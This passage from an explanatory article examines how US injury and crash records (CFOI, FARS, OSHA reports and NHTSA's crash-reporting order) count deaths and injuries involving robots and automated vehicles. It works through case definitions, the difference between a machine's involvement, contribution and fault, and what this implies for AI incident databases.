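# Counting deaths and injuries from robots and automated vehicles, and what the records imply for AI incident databases

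## What injury records are and who keeps them

Injury surveillance is the ongoing collection of data on injuries and deaths to identify patterns and trends. Governments have long done this for workplaces and roads, and their records now include deaths and injuries from industrial robots and automated vehicles. The United States has no single register of these events. Several organizations keep records, each for its own purposes, and a given death may appear in four sets of records or in none.

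On January 25, 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to fetch parts. The arm of a robot working in the same rack struck and killed him.

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system engaged hit a truck trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an overview from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes it as the first fatal crash with driving automation engaged.

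Either death enters an official count only if somebody finds it, decides that it fits a written rule, and records what part the machine played. Williams's death is not in the official US count of deaths from injuries at work, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* (CFOI), because the census only begins in 1992. Had Williams died later, government staff would have gathered several documents, such as a death certificate, a workers' compensation report and news stories. They would have checked that Williams was at work and that an injury contributed to the death, and then coded the object that did the harm. If the robot had been described only as a "machine" in every document, the death would still be in the census, but nobody looking for robots would find it. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, searched for robot-related deaths, and its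 *Robotics in the Workplace* reports 41 from 1992 to 2017.

Brown's death meets the criteria for the *Fatality Analysis Reporting System* (FARS), the national file of fatal crashes run by the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The crash must involve a motor vehicle on a road open to the public, and someone must die within 30 days. State analysts fill in the file from existing documents, so they can record Autopilot only if a police officer or someone else wrote it down. NHTSA's order that companies report crashes of automated vehicles would have produced a second record, but the agency did not issue it until 2021.

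### Count, exposure and rate

A count is the number of events that fit a definition in a given place and period. Exposure is how much opportunity there was for harm, such as miles driven or hours worked near robots. A rate is the count divided by the exposure.

In an invented example, a warehouse company's staff work 2 million hours near robots in one year and suffer 4 robot injuries, a rate of 2 per million hours. The next year the company opens new sites, and its staff work 5 million hours near robots and suffer 8 robot injuries. The number of injuries has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a fifth, to 1.6 per million hours.

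Both figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. The count matters to the clinic that treats the injured, because it has twice the work. A worker who wants to know whether an hour beside a robot has become more dangerous needs the rate. The rate alone doesn't show whether the robots themselves improved, because the new sites may be less busy.

Counts and rates also diverge in real tables, though less sharply. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collects employers' reports of severe injuries. For wholesale trade, OSHA's *2024 Annual Report* lists 610 hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses in 2024, slightly above the yearly average of 608 from 2015 to 2023, but the rate fell from 10.7 to 10.3 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers (part-time jobs are combined into full-time ones). On the roads, NHTSA's *Overview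 of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* gives 39,254 deaths in 2024, down 4.3 percent from 41,025 the year before. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell a little faster, from 1.26 to 1.19, because Americans drove more.

An injury rate is less reliable when its numerator and denominator don't match, as in the same OSHA report. Its overall rate for 2024 is 6.7 per 100,000 workers, based on a numerator of 9,755, but employers sent in only 9,034 reports that year. The larger figure counts outcomes, so a worker who lost a finger and was also hospitalized counts twice.

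The denominator is a bigger problem. A rate of 6.7 on 9,755 cases implies about 146 million full-time workers, roughly the whole US workforce, but OSHA estimates that the reports cover employers of about half of US workers. The true rate among covered workers is therefore probably close to double the printed one. The printed rates can still be compared from year to year if the covered share stays about the same, but they can't be compared with rates from other sources.

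### The record keepers

The table lists the record systems that matter most for robots and automated vehicles, along with the databases people have begun to build for AI.

| System | What triggers a record | Who files it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFOI | A death from an injury at work | Government staff, from several documents per death | Nonfatal injuries, most illnesses (including most heart attacks), ordinary commutes |
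| OSHA Severe Injury Reports | A hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | The employer | Deaths, lesser injuries, crashes on public roads, most employers under state-run safety programs |
| Workers' compensation claims | A request for medical costs or lost pay | The worker or employer, to an insurer or state agency | Injuries nobody claims for, workers without cover, bystanders |
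| Police crash reports | A crash that an officer writes up | The police | Many minor crashes, and whatever the officer did not learn |
| FARS | A death within 30 days of a crash on a public road | State analysts, from police reports and other existing records | Later deaths, deaths off public roads, nonfatal crashes |
| Standing General Order | A crash above set thresholds of harm, with the automation engaged at the time or up to 30 seconds before | The manufacturers and operators that the order names | Crashes the company never hears of, and the miles its vehicles drive |
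| News-based AI incident databases | A published account that links an AI system to harm | Editors, researchers or volunteers | Harm that nobody publishes, and any measure of use |

These systems overlap. Suppose a courier dies on a public road, at work, in a car with driver assistance switched on. The death belongs in both CFOI and FARS. The courier's family may file a compensation claim, and the carmaker must report the crash under NHTSA's order if it learns of it. The death would not appear in OSHA's severe injury data, which excludes deaths as well as incidents on public streets and highways. Adding these tables together would count the same courier several times. Other deaths are missing from all the work and traffic systems. If a robot crushes a visitor on a factory tour, none of them would count the death, because the visitor was neither working nor on a road, and a news story may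 be the only public record.

Some omissions are small and well measured. The National Safety Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* estimates that FARS misses 800 to 1,000 deaths, a few percent of the total, because of its 30-day limit. CFOI has no such limit. When a worker dies long after an injury, its staff count the death in the year it occurred.

The size of other gaps is unknown. Police report more than 6 million crashes a year, and NHTSA estimates national figures from a sample of about 50,000 of those reports, collected at 60 sites. NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026) lists fields for whether a vehicle had an automation system, the system's level, and the level engaged during the crash. But the coders work only from the police report, and an officer at the roadside often can't tell what the software was doing.

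### Automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system (ADS). It does the whole driving task while engaged, at least under set conditions, such as certain streets or weather. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel runs on an ADS. A Level 2 driver assistance system controls both steering and speed, but a human driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. The Autopilot in Brown's car was a Level 2 system, so it still relied on him to watch the road, although many people remember the crash at Williston as the first death in a self-driving car.

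The distinction also affects the records, because it largely determines who finds out about a crash. Companies usually run ADS vehicles in fleets, with many sensors and a data link to the company. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners. Their manufacturers may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns, and even then may not learn that the system was on. NTSB investigators found that Ford had no mechanism for learning of two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that met the order's criteria. They concluded that no one can be sure the Level 2 data are complete.

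Differences in reporting have a large effect on the totals. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice asking for renewed approval of the order, the agency expects about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes a year and 3,704 of Level 2 crashes, even though Level 2 systems are on millions of cars and ADS fleets are tiny by comparison. The two totals can't be compared to judge which kind of system is safer, because companies must report minor ADS crashes that they need not report for Level 2, they hear of far more ADS crashes, and a robotaxi may be on the road for much of the day.

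The labels are not fully reliable either. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies entered Level 2 systems as ADS or ADS as Level 2 systems, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the entries.

### What the records are for

People collect injury records to find defective products, compensate the injured, learn how accidents happen, or measure injury rates. Many systems serve more than one of these purposes, but usually one purpose shaped the reporting form, the deadline and the rule for what to include.

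A system for finding defects has to be fast and tolerate false alarms. Before 2021, NHTSA relied on quarterly reports from manufacturers. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that these were inadequate because a manufacturer had to report a death only when somebody had already made a claim or alleged a defect, and because the reports did not identify vehicles with automation. Under the Standing General Order, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of hearing about them, even if what they hear is an unproven allegation. Some commenters on the 2026 notice asked for independent verification of the reports, but NHTSA refused because checking would delay the warning. It also declined to collect mileage, which it said would change the program's focus and add to the burden on companies. It described the order as "an early-warning mechanism"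 that it had not designed for comparing one technology with another. This trade-off is reasonable for an investigator, because a single strange crash can justify a closer look whatever the mileage, but the records lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Workers' compensation records exist to establish whether an injured worker is owed money. An insurer needs to know whether the worker was covered, whether the job caused the injury, and how much the treatment and lost wages cost. It may not need to know the make of the robot. The number of claims can also rise or fall when a state changes its benefit rules, even if the work is no more or less dangerous.

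Investigations meant for learning examine a few cases in depth. Examples are NTSB inquiries and the reports NIOSH publishes on individual workplace deaths, which recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The two Ford crashes were enough to expose a gap in the reporting of Level 2 crashes and to support a recommendation that new Level 2 cars automatically notify their makers after a serious crash. But they couldn't show how many other crashes had been missed because of that gap. News-based AI incident databases mostly share the aim of learning, and a collection of instructive cases can be very useful without being a representative sample.

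To measure a rate, an agency needs a stable definition, an exposure figure for the same population, and either every case or a sample with known odds of selection. CFOI tries to count every case, so its staff consult several documents for each death. NHTSA draws its sample of police reports with known odds in three stages (areas, then police forces, then individual reports) and weights each report to represent those not selected. All this takes time. The manual that covers the sample through 2024 came out in April 2026, much too late to warn anyone about a faulty software release.

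OSHA's severe injury reports serve mainly to prompt action. After a report, OSHA either inspects the workplace or asks the employer to investigate. OSHA also publishes rates based on the reports, though it acknowledges that some employers fail to report and cautions that the data are not statistically representative of US workers.

The purpose of a reporting system limits what its data can support, though not absolutely. A company that runs its own ADS fleet probably knows of nearly every serious crash, so its reports under the order may be close to complete for those crashes, and a researcher who gets the fleet's mileage elsewhere can try to calculate a rate. A rate for Level 2 cars would be much less reliable, even with mileage data, because the reports omit crashes that the manufacturer never heard about. NHTSA also has some interest in trends, and it keeps the 30-second window partly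 because a change would make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

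## Deciding which events count and what part the machine played

A case definition is the written rule that decides whether an event goes into a count. A case definition for robots or automated vehicles must specify which machines qualify, whether the machine must have been operating itself, how the machine must be linked to the harm, how severe the harm must be, and whose harm counts. The link to the harm causes the most confusion, because people use "robot accident" both for an accident in which a robot was present and for one that a robot caused.

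### Which machines qualify

One option is to define the machine by how it is built. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986), which reports a NIOSH investigation of a death at a die-casting plant, uses the definition from the Robot Institute of America, an industry body. Under that definition, a robot is a reprogrammable manipulator that moves material, parts or tools through variable programmed motions to do a variety of tasks. An arm that welds car bodies clearly fits.

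Newer machines fit the definition less well. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes injuries from two "new types of robots". One is a driverless forklift that navigates a warehouse with lasers and reflectors but has forks where the definition seems to expect an arm. The other is a demolition machine that has an arm but follows a worker's remote-control commands instead of a program.

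A narrow definition keeps the count comparable over decades and is simple enough for a clerk to apply. A broad definition includes new machines while people are still learning how they injure workers, but the count grows whenever manufacturers start calling more products robots, even if no more people get hurt. Recording the type of machine in its own field avoids most of this trade-off. US injury data had no standard codes for machine type when Schoonover and colleagues wrote, so Washington State's investigators searched for cases by keyword.

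NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines an ADS by what the system can do, except that a prototype also counts if its maker intends the mature version to be an ADS, whether or not a safety operator is inside. Without that exception, a company could argue that a test car needing constant human supervision isn't an ADS because it cannot yet do the whole driving task. But where a crash is counted then depends partly on what the maker intends. The Tesla Model Y appears in NHTSA's records both as a Level 2 car, when a private owner drives it on Autopilot, and as an ADS vehicle, when it works as a Tesla robotaxi.

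### Whether the machine was operating itself

The strictest rule counts an event only if the machine was controlling itself at the moment of harm, which can exclude many relevant cases. Sanderson and colleagues cite a series of 36 robot injuries in Sweden, of which 14 happened in normal operation and 15 while somebody was repairing, programming or setting up the robot. In some of those 15 cases, the robot was probably moving under a person's command. The strictest rule would exclude these cases, although they would be useful to anyone trying to make robots safer to maintain.

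With cars, the difficulty is deciding how recently the system must have been on for a crash to count. In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles with Autopilot on. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 such crashes, in which Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before impact. Counting only crashes with the system engaged at impact would have excluded many of the crashes that prompted the investigation. In a later group of 55 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds. Such cases are the main argument for also counting crashes that happen shortly after a system switches off, and NHTSA's order uses a window of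 30 seconds.

A window also includes crashes in which a human had deliberately taken over. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted the crashes that companies reported to NHTSA by who was in control at impact. In 2021, 39 percent involved a safety driver who had intentionally switched the ADS off or was otherwise driving without it. In the first half of 2025 the figure was about 4 percent, because most of the vehicles no longer had a safety driver. Counting by who was in control at impact, rather than using a window, would have reduced the 2021 total by more than a third but barely changed the 2025 total.

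Remote control is harder to classify. Samaa TV describes a crash in Austin in July 2025, in which a Tesla robotaxi's software failed to move the car forward from a standstill. A remote operator took over, steered left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. A human was driving, but only because the software had got stuck. In one of the demolition cases from Washington State, a worker was moving a power cable when the controller at his waist bumped against the machine, which moved and crushed him against a wall. Researchers studying autonomy would leave that case out, while those studying how close workers can safely stand to powerful machines would keep it. Both groups can use the same records if each entry includes who or what was in control during the event and just before it.

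### How severe the harm must be, and whose harm counts

Few deaths go entirely unnoticed, so a count of deaths alone is hard to get badly wrong, but there may be too few to learn anything from for years. Counting every minor incident provides plenty of cases, but whether an incident is recorded depends heavily on who saw it.

NHTSA's order falls in between. Any crash in its scope counts if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if an air bag deploys, or if a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For ADS vehicles, a crash also counts if a vehicle is towed away or property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Damage below $1,000 counts only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle in the crash or if it struck something. The rule for minor damage therefore depends on the machine's role, since a light dent counts if a robotaxi hits another car but not if the other car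 hits it.

Minor crashes can be informative. Electrek (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Tesla robotaxi entering a parking lot in Dallas at 5 mph hit a thin chain across the entrance. A Tesla had done the same thing in Austin at 6 mph the previous September. Either crash alone looks trivial, and a database limited to injuries would have left out both, but together they suggest that the cars have trouble with thin chains and might also hit a rope or a child's bicycle lock.

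The wording of a severity scale can also change what an injury count means. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the fields used before the latest amendment, ranks injuries largely by treatment. "Serious" meant hospital or emergency treatment, "moderate" meant other medical treatment, and "minor" meant that nobody needed treatment. More recent reports use labels such as "minor w/ hospitalization", a combination the older scale did not allow, so a total of "minor" injuries from before and after the change mixes two different categories. The severity field also records the most severe injury anyone alleged, whether or not a doctor confirmed it.

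Counts of harm usually cover the machine's users, workers, or everyone. Workplace records cover only workers, for reasons of jurisdiction. NHTSA's order covers everyone, including people in the other vehicle and pedestrians whom the other vehicle hits. That suits cars, because the people outside them never agreed to the risk. But riders and bystanders face different risks and need different denominators, so one combined figure can hide the fact that a vehicle protects its passengers well but endangers cyclists. Here too, it is best to count everyone and record each person's role.

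### Involvement, contribution and fault

Suppose a robotaxi stops beside a bicycle lane and a passenger opens the door into a cyclist. The robotaxi was involved because it was operating and part of the event. Its behavior contributed if stopping somewhere else, or warning the passenger, would probably have prevented the injury or made it less severe. Whether the robotaxi's maker was at fault is a separate question that depends on what it owed the cyclist and whether it fell short.

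Involvement is the easiest of these links to establish. It suits early warning, when nobody yet knows which events matter, and comparison with ordinary crash totals, which include drivers hit by someone else. Engineers and safety inspectors trying to prevent the next injury need to know whether the machine contributed. A machine can contribute without malfunctioning, since it can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone, and it can be one cause among several. Fault matters for compensation, punishment and recalls. A machine can't be at fault in the way a person can, so the nearest equivalent is a finding that it has a defect.

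The AI Incident Database's *Incident 525* concerns a Tesla that crashed in self-driving mode, under conditions its software didn't support, injuring its driver. The driver sued, and a jury found that no damages were warranted. The database's editors still list the crash, which is sensible for a collection meant for learning, but the entry isn't evidence that Tesla was liable.

### Whether to count every involvement

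One reason to count every involvement is that the companies file the reports. If companies had to report only crashes that their software contributed to, each would have to judge its own software before deciding whether to tell the regulator. The order avoids this by covering even crashes whose details the company disputes, as NHTSA explains.

Establishing whether the machine contributed also takes time. The order's shortest deadline is five days, but investigators can need many months and may still fail. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined 956 crashes, had video and data logs for many of them, and could not classify 131.

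A vehicle that another driver hits may have helped cause the crash. Wiacek looked at ADS vehicles that were struck from behind with no safety driver. Of these, 78 percent were stopped, 13 percent were moving at a steady lower speed, and 9 percent were slowing down. Any single crash in the last group looks like the other driver's mistake, but an unusually large number of them might mean that the software brakes too suddenly. Nobody could have seen that pattern if companies had left these crashes out of their reports.

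The argument against is that the total becomes very hard to interpret. Wiacek's data cover 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, of which 1,437 involved cars and other light vehicles. The ADS vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of rear-end crashes and 94 percent of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. Together with the crashes in which another vehicle or object backed into the ADS vehicle, these come to roughly 910, or 63 percent of the light-vehicle total. Removing them would leave about 530. Espeland (2026), who presented the same set of crashes for NHTSA, described the results as descriptive statistics and made no claim about safety.

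In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026), who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, asked NHTSA to change the order's definition of a crash. Marsh argued that the present definition "mixes preventable system failures with unrelated incidents" and makes it impossible to compare manufacturers fairly. Under the proposal, companies would report events that the system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated. They would not report minor fender benders or crashes in which another party struck a stationary vehicle.

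Marsh is right that the raw total is a poor measure of how well the software drives. But excluding every crash in which the automated vehicle was stationary would also remove crashes where a robotaxi had stopped for no good reason in a fast lane, which is the kind of failure a regulator would want to find. The rest of the proposal would require the company to work out what its own software could have done differently. Counting every crash involving an automated vehicle and classifying them afterwards seems better to me, because analysts can narrow a broad count, as Wiacek did, but they can't add crashes that nobody reported.

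### Workers who entered a robot's space with the power on

Sanderson and colleagues describe the death they investigated as the first publicly documented robot fatality in the United States, although a robot had killed Robert Williams at Ford five years earlier. On July 21, 1984, a 34-year-old die-cast operator entered the work envelope, the space a robot can reach, while the robot was running. He had an air hose, and co-workers thought he wanted to clean scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later.

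The investigators wrote that the major factor "may have been his own behavior". Three weeks earlier, he had finished a week-long course that warned against entering the robot's envelope, and colleagues had warned him too. But the investigators also found many other problems. The safety rail had gaps 32 and 19 inches wide. The company had installed the pole as a safety device to stop the arm if it moved erratically, but this created the place where the man was crushed. Neither he nor the managers had recognized the danger. Software that reversed the robot when it met an obstruction might have saved him.

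A driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old warehouse worker in Washington State in 2015. Its sensors had detected an obstruction, so it stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe the worker did not press the emergency stop before he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view, to pull away a piece of plastic. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work, as designed, and the forks came down on him.

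Counting a machine as a contributor only if it malfunctioned would be a poor rule, because it would exclude both deaths and hide the two features most worth changing: the robot keeps pushing against a person, and the forklift restarts without checking under its forks. Under the broader test, both machines contributed, and so did the workers' decisions to go in with the power on. Neither investigation determines legal fault. NIOSH and its state partners investigate to prevent further deaths, and their recommendations in the forklift case concern the employer's procedures and training.

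### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB confirmed that the ADS was in control. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The board adopted its full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months after the crash.

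The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late to respond within the system's specifications. Vasquez was looking down towards the center console, where she had put her phone.

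The board also examined Uber. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its later software would have recognized Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Although this is the company's own estimate, it is strong evidence that the software contributed to the death, because Uber was in effect admitting that better software would probably have prevented it.

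The criminal case concerned only the operator's conduct. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and that in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Motor Authority says that the safety board had named her failure to watch the road as the main cause. A database that records only one cause per event would therefore probably list this death as human error, and a search for failures of automated driving would miss it.

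### How NHTSA sorted the Autopilot crashes

NHTSA faced the same problem across hundreds of crashes in its Autopilot investigation. Its original list had 11 collisions at emergency scenes. It added six and removed one, in Laguna Beach, because the vehicle the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with no lights on. The agency also reviewed 191 crashes that followed a wider range of patterns. It set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or because there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver had not responded adequately to the road.

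Tesla's system checked for attention partly by detecting hands on the steering wheel. In 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. Most drivers in the emergency-scene crashes also received an alert only in the final minute or not at all. They had apparently passed the system's checks without paying enough attention to avoid a crash.

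Before closing its investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 and sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 111, the driver had inadvertently switched off Autopilot's steering, and in 145 the car lost grip on a slippery road.

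The summary says the 489 crashes were excluded because data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The table shows only 377 crashes in those categories: 131 indeterminate, 165 with the other vehicle at fault, and 81 that were unrelated or in which Autopilot was not fully engaged. The remaining 112 consist of 37 labelled "other" and 75 involving Full Self-Driving Beta, another Tesla driver assistance feature. In 2022 NHTSA had grouped Full Self-Driving with the versions of Autopilot. Those 75 crashes, one of them fatal, seem to have been excluded because of how the agency defined Autopilot.

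Of the 956 crashes, 29 were fatal. Only 13 of the fatal crashes, all frontal collisions, were among the 467. Four more were in the indeterminate group, so the true number could be somewhat higher. NHTSA relied on detailed analysis of video and vehicle data for 446 crashes, but mainly on Tesla's narratives for the other 510, with video and logs for only some of them.

To judge the drivers' attention, the agency estimated how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes where it could do so. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard, including 19 with more than ten seconds. Where the data showed what drivers did, 82 percent had either not braked or braked less than a second before impact.

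NHTSA used those figures as evidence against the car's design, although they look like evidence against the drivers, who had agreed to supervise it. The agency had argued in 2022 that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect, particularly if the designer could have foreseen the misuse. In 2024 it concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers' attention with controls that encouraged them to trust it. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

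This is good evidence that the design contributed to the crashes NHTSA examined, but it doesn't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. People also hit visible hazards in ordinary cars, and NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the crash rate uncertain. In 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

### A rear-end crash and a pothole

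Two reports from September 2026 show what the order collects today. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces both under their NHTSA numbers, 30270-16816 and 13781-17015.

In the first, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo robotaxi was waiting at a red light in Atlanta at 3:46 a.m. when a car moved into its turning lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the robotaxi alleged a moderate injury. According to Waymo, the robotaxi did nothing to cause the crash.

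Waymo filed the report under the order's monthly rule for property damage. Because another vehicle struck the Waymo while it was stationary, the rule's text implies that the company expected more than $1,000 of damage. If the expected damage had been lower than that, the passenger's injury would have made the crash reportable only if the passenger had gone to hospital. The crash was therefore counted because of the property damage, though most readers would care more about the injury.

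The other report, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, concerns a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders inside. One rider later alleged that they had sought medical care. The report's severity label is "minor w/ hospitalization", but the narrative doesn't mention a hospital.

It is unclear whether the software contributed. It chose the speed and the path, and a careful human might have slowed down or steered around the pothole, but the narrative doesn't say how large or visible the pothole was. A Waymo robotaxi also hit a pothole in Dallas in November 2025, at 9 mph and with no reported injury, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The lower speed may have helped, but we can't tell from this comparison because the potholes were different. The order applies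 only to companies, so a private driver who hit either pothole would not have had to report it under the order.

### The same cases under each link

The table scores six of these events. A fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 represents the Autopilot investigation. A Tesla Model Y hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time. Contribution means that different behavior by the machine would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Fault means that a court or regulator held the machine defective or its maker responsible. Cases without such a finding don't count, even if a court might have reached one. The Warrenton crash counts as fault because of the general finding about Autopilot's design, since NHTSA did not rule on that crash separately.

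| Case | Machine involved | Machine's behavior contributed | Machine or maker at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die-cast worker, 1984 | Yes | Yes: the robot pinned him and kept pressing | No finding |
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Yes | Yes: it restarted as designed | No finding |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Yes: it never identified the pedestrian | Disputable: the court convicted the operator, but the safety board found failings at the company |
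| Tesla on Autopilot, Warrenton, 2023 | Yes | Yes: weak checks on the driver's attention | Yes, through the defect finding |
| Stopped Waymo, Atlanta, 2026 | Yes | No, on the company's account | No finding |
| Tesla robotaxi and pothole, Dallas, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No finding |
| Total events | 6 | 4, or 5 with the pothole | 1, or 2 with Tempe |
| Fatal events | 4 | 4 | 1, or 2 with Tempe |

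## Finding robot deaths and injuries in workplace records

Somebody had already identified every case in the table above as a robot case. For a national count, a researcher has to find the robot deaths among the thousands of people who die from injuries at work in the United States each year. Researchers can find deaths involving many machines in CFOI, such as forklifts, by searching for the machine's code, but robots had no code of their own through 2022.

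### Why the injury codes don't find robots

The codes belong to the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses both for CFOI and for its survey of nonfatal injuries. Some of its codes cover robots, but only along with other machines. For example, one category of medical equipment includes surgical robots and many devices that are not robots. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives this example to explain why a search by code would not work.

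Of the 41 deaths that Layne found, staff had coded 29 under machinery, seven under vehicles and five under something else. The most common code, used for nine deaths, was "product assembly machinery, n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified). Anyone who retrieved all the deaths under these codes would also retrieve deaths caused by ordinary presses, conveyors and forklifts, and would have to work out which machines were robots.

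NIOSH has known about the problem since at least 1986, when Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the institute was setting up a program with state and federal safety agencies to track robot accidents. More than thirty years later, Schoonover and colleagues were still asking for a standard way to classify robot injuries.

### Layne's search of the death records

Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, had access to restricted CFOI files that include a short written account of each death. Layne searched these accounts for words that suggest a robot and then read the matches.

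The main keywords were "robot" and "cobot" (a robot built to work close to people). Others were "autonomous", "driverless", "self-driven", "laser guided", "bionic", "exoskeleton", and the abbreviations for automated and laser-guided vehicles. Layne also searched for "lifting arm" together with a machine that robots often serve, such as a die-casting machine or a palletizer, which stacks goods for shipping. Searching for brand names would have been useless because the narratives leave out proprietary information.

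Layne then read each matching narrative and kept only deaths that involved a robot. Under this fairly broad rule, a death counted if a robot arm knocked a worker into a second machine that killed them, or if a worker died in a fall from a height during maintenance on a robot. A death did not count if the narrative mentioned a robot only because the victim normally worked with one.

In a second reading, Layne recorded the type of robot, whether it was fixed or mobile, whether it had touched the victim while moving under its own power, and whether anyone was doing maintenance on it. The period spanned two versions of OIICS, so Layne recoded the deaths from 1992 to 2010 by hand under the newer version. This was to avoid a series break, a point where a change of coding makes earlier and later figures impossible to compare.

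The search confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the worker. The other nine may include falls and secondary collisions, but some of the narratives may have been too short to describe the contact. Fixed robots accounted for 34 deaths and mobile ones for seven. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each, more than any other state, which fits with their large car industries.

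Maintenance came up in 24 of the 41 narratives, and 17 of these described the kind of maintenance. In 12 of the 17, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are mostly quick jobs to get a line running again, which may be partly why workers do them with the power on.

The figure of 24 is a minimum, since staff may not always have recorded that maintenance was going on. Such omissions also make it hard to see a trend. Maintenance appears in the narratives for 8 of the 19 deaths from 1992 to 2004 and 16 of the 22 from 2005 to 2017. But the share of narratives that included the type of robot also rose, from 10 of 19 to 20 of 22, and from 2011 the census gave staff much more space to write. Maintenance may have become a more common setting for robot deaths, or staff may have described deaths more fully.

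Layne found nine deaths in each of the five-year periods starting in 1998, 2003 and 2013, and seven in the one starting in 2008. If the fuller narratives made later robot deaths easier to find, the true number may have fallen even though the count stayed roughly steady.

### Why the true number is probably higher

Layne expected the search to have missed some deaths, for two reasons. It could only find narratives that contained one of its keywords, and these left out some plausible terms, such as "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot). Some narratives also had too little detail for Layne to confirm that a robot was involved.

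The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 narratives. The other five matched only on other keywords, which is evidence that staff sometimes describe a robot without calling it one. These five deaths don't show how often staff used words that weren't on the list, or just wrote "machine".

The census probably misses few of these deaths. Layne cites a Michigan study that compared death certificates with a system drawing on several sources. The certificates alone were a good way to identify work deaths in manufacturing and deaths involving machinery, and the census also uses many other documents. The missing robot deaths are therefore more likely to be in the census, but not recognized as robot deaths, than to be absent from it.

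An earlier search of OSHA incident reports found fewer deaths. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, from the robot industry's trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation, reports that the search found 37 robot accidents from 1984 to 2013, 27 of them fatal. Layne found 32 deaths in the shorter period from 1992 to 2012. The two searches may have used different definitions, but the comparison suggests that incident reports from one agency are a poor substitute for a census that combines several sources.

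### 61 deaths or 41

NIOSH had published another count before Layne's. In October 2017, when it announced its new Center for Occupational Robotics Research, NIOSH (2017) said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2015. Layne's count covers two more years but is lower by 20.

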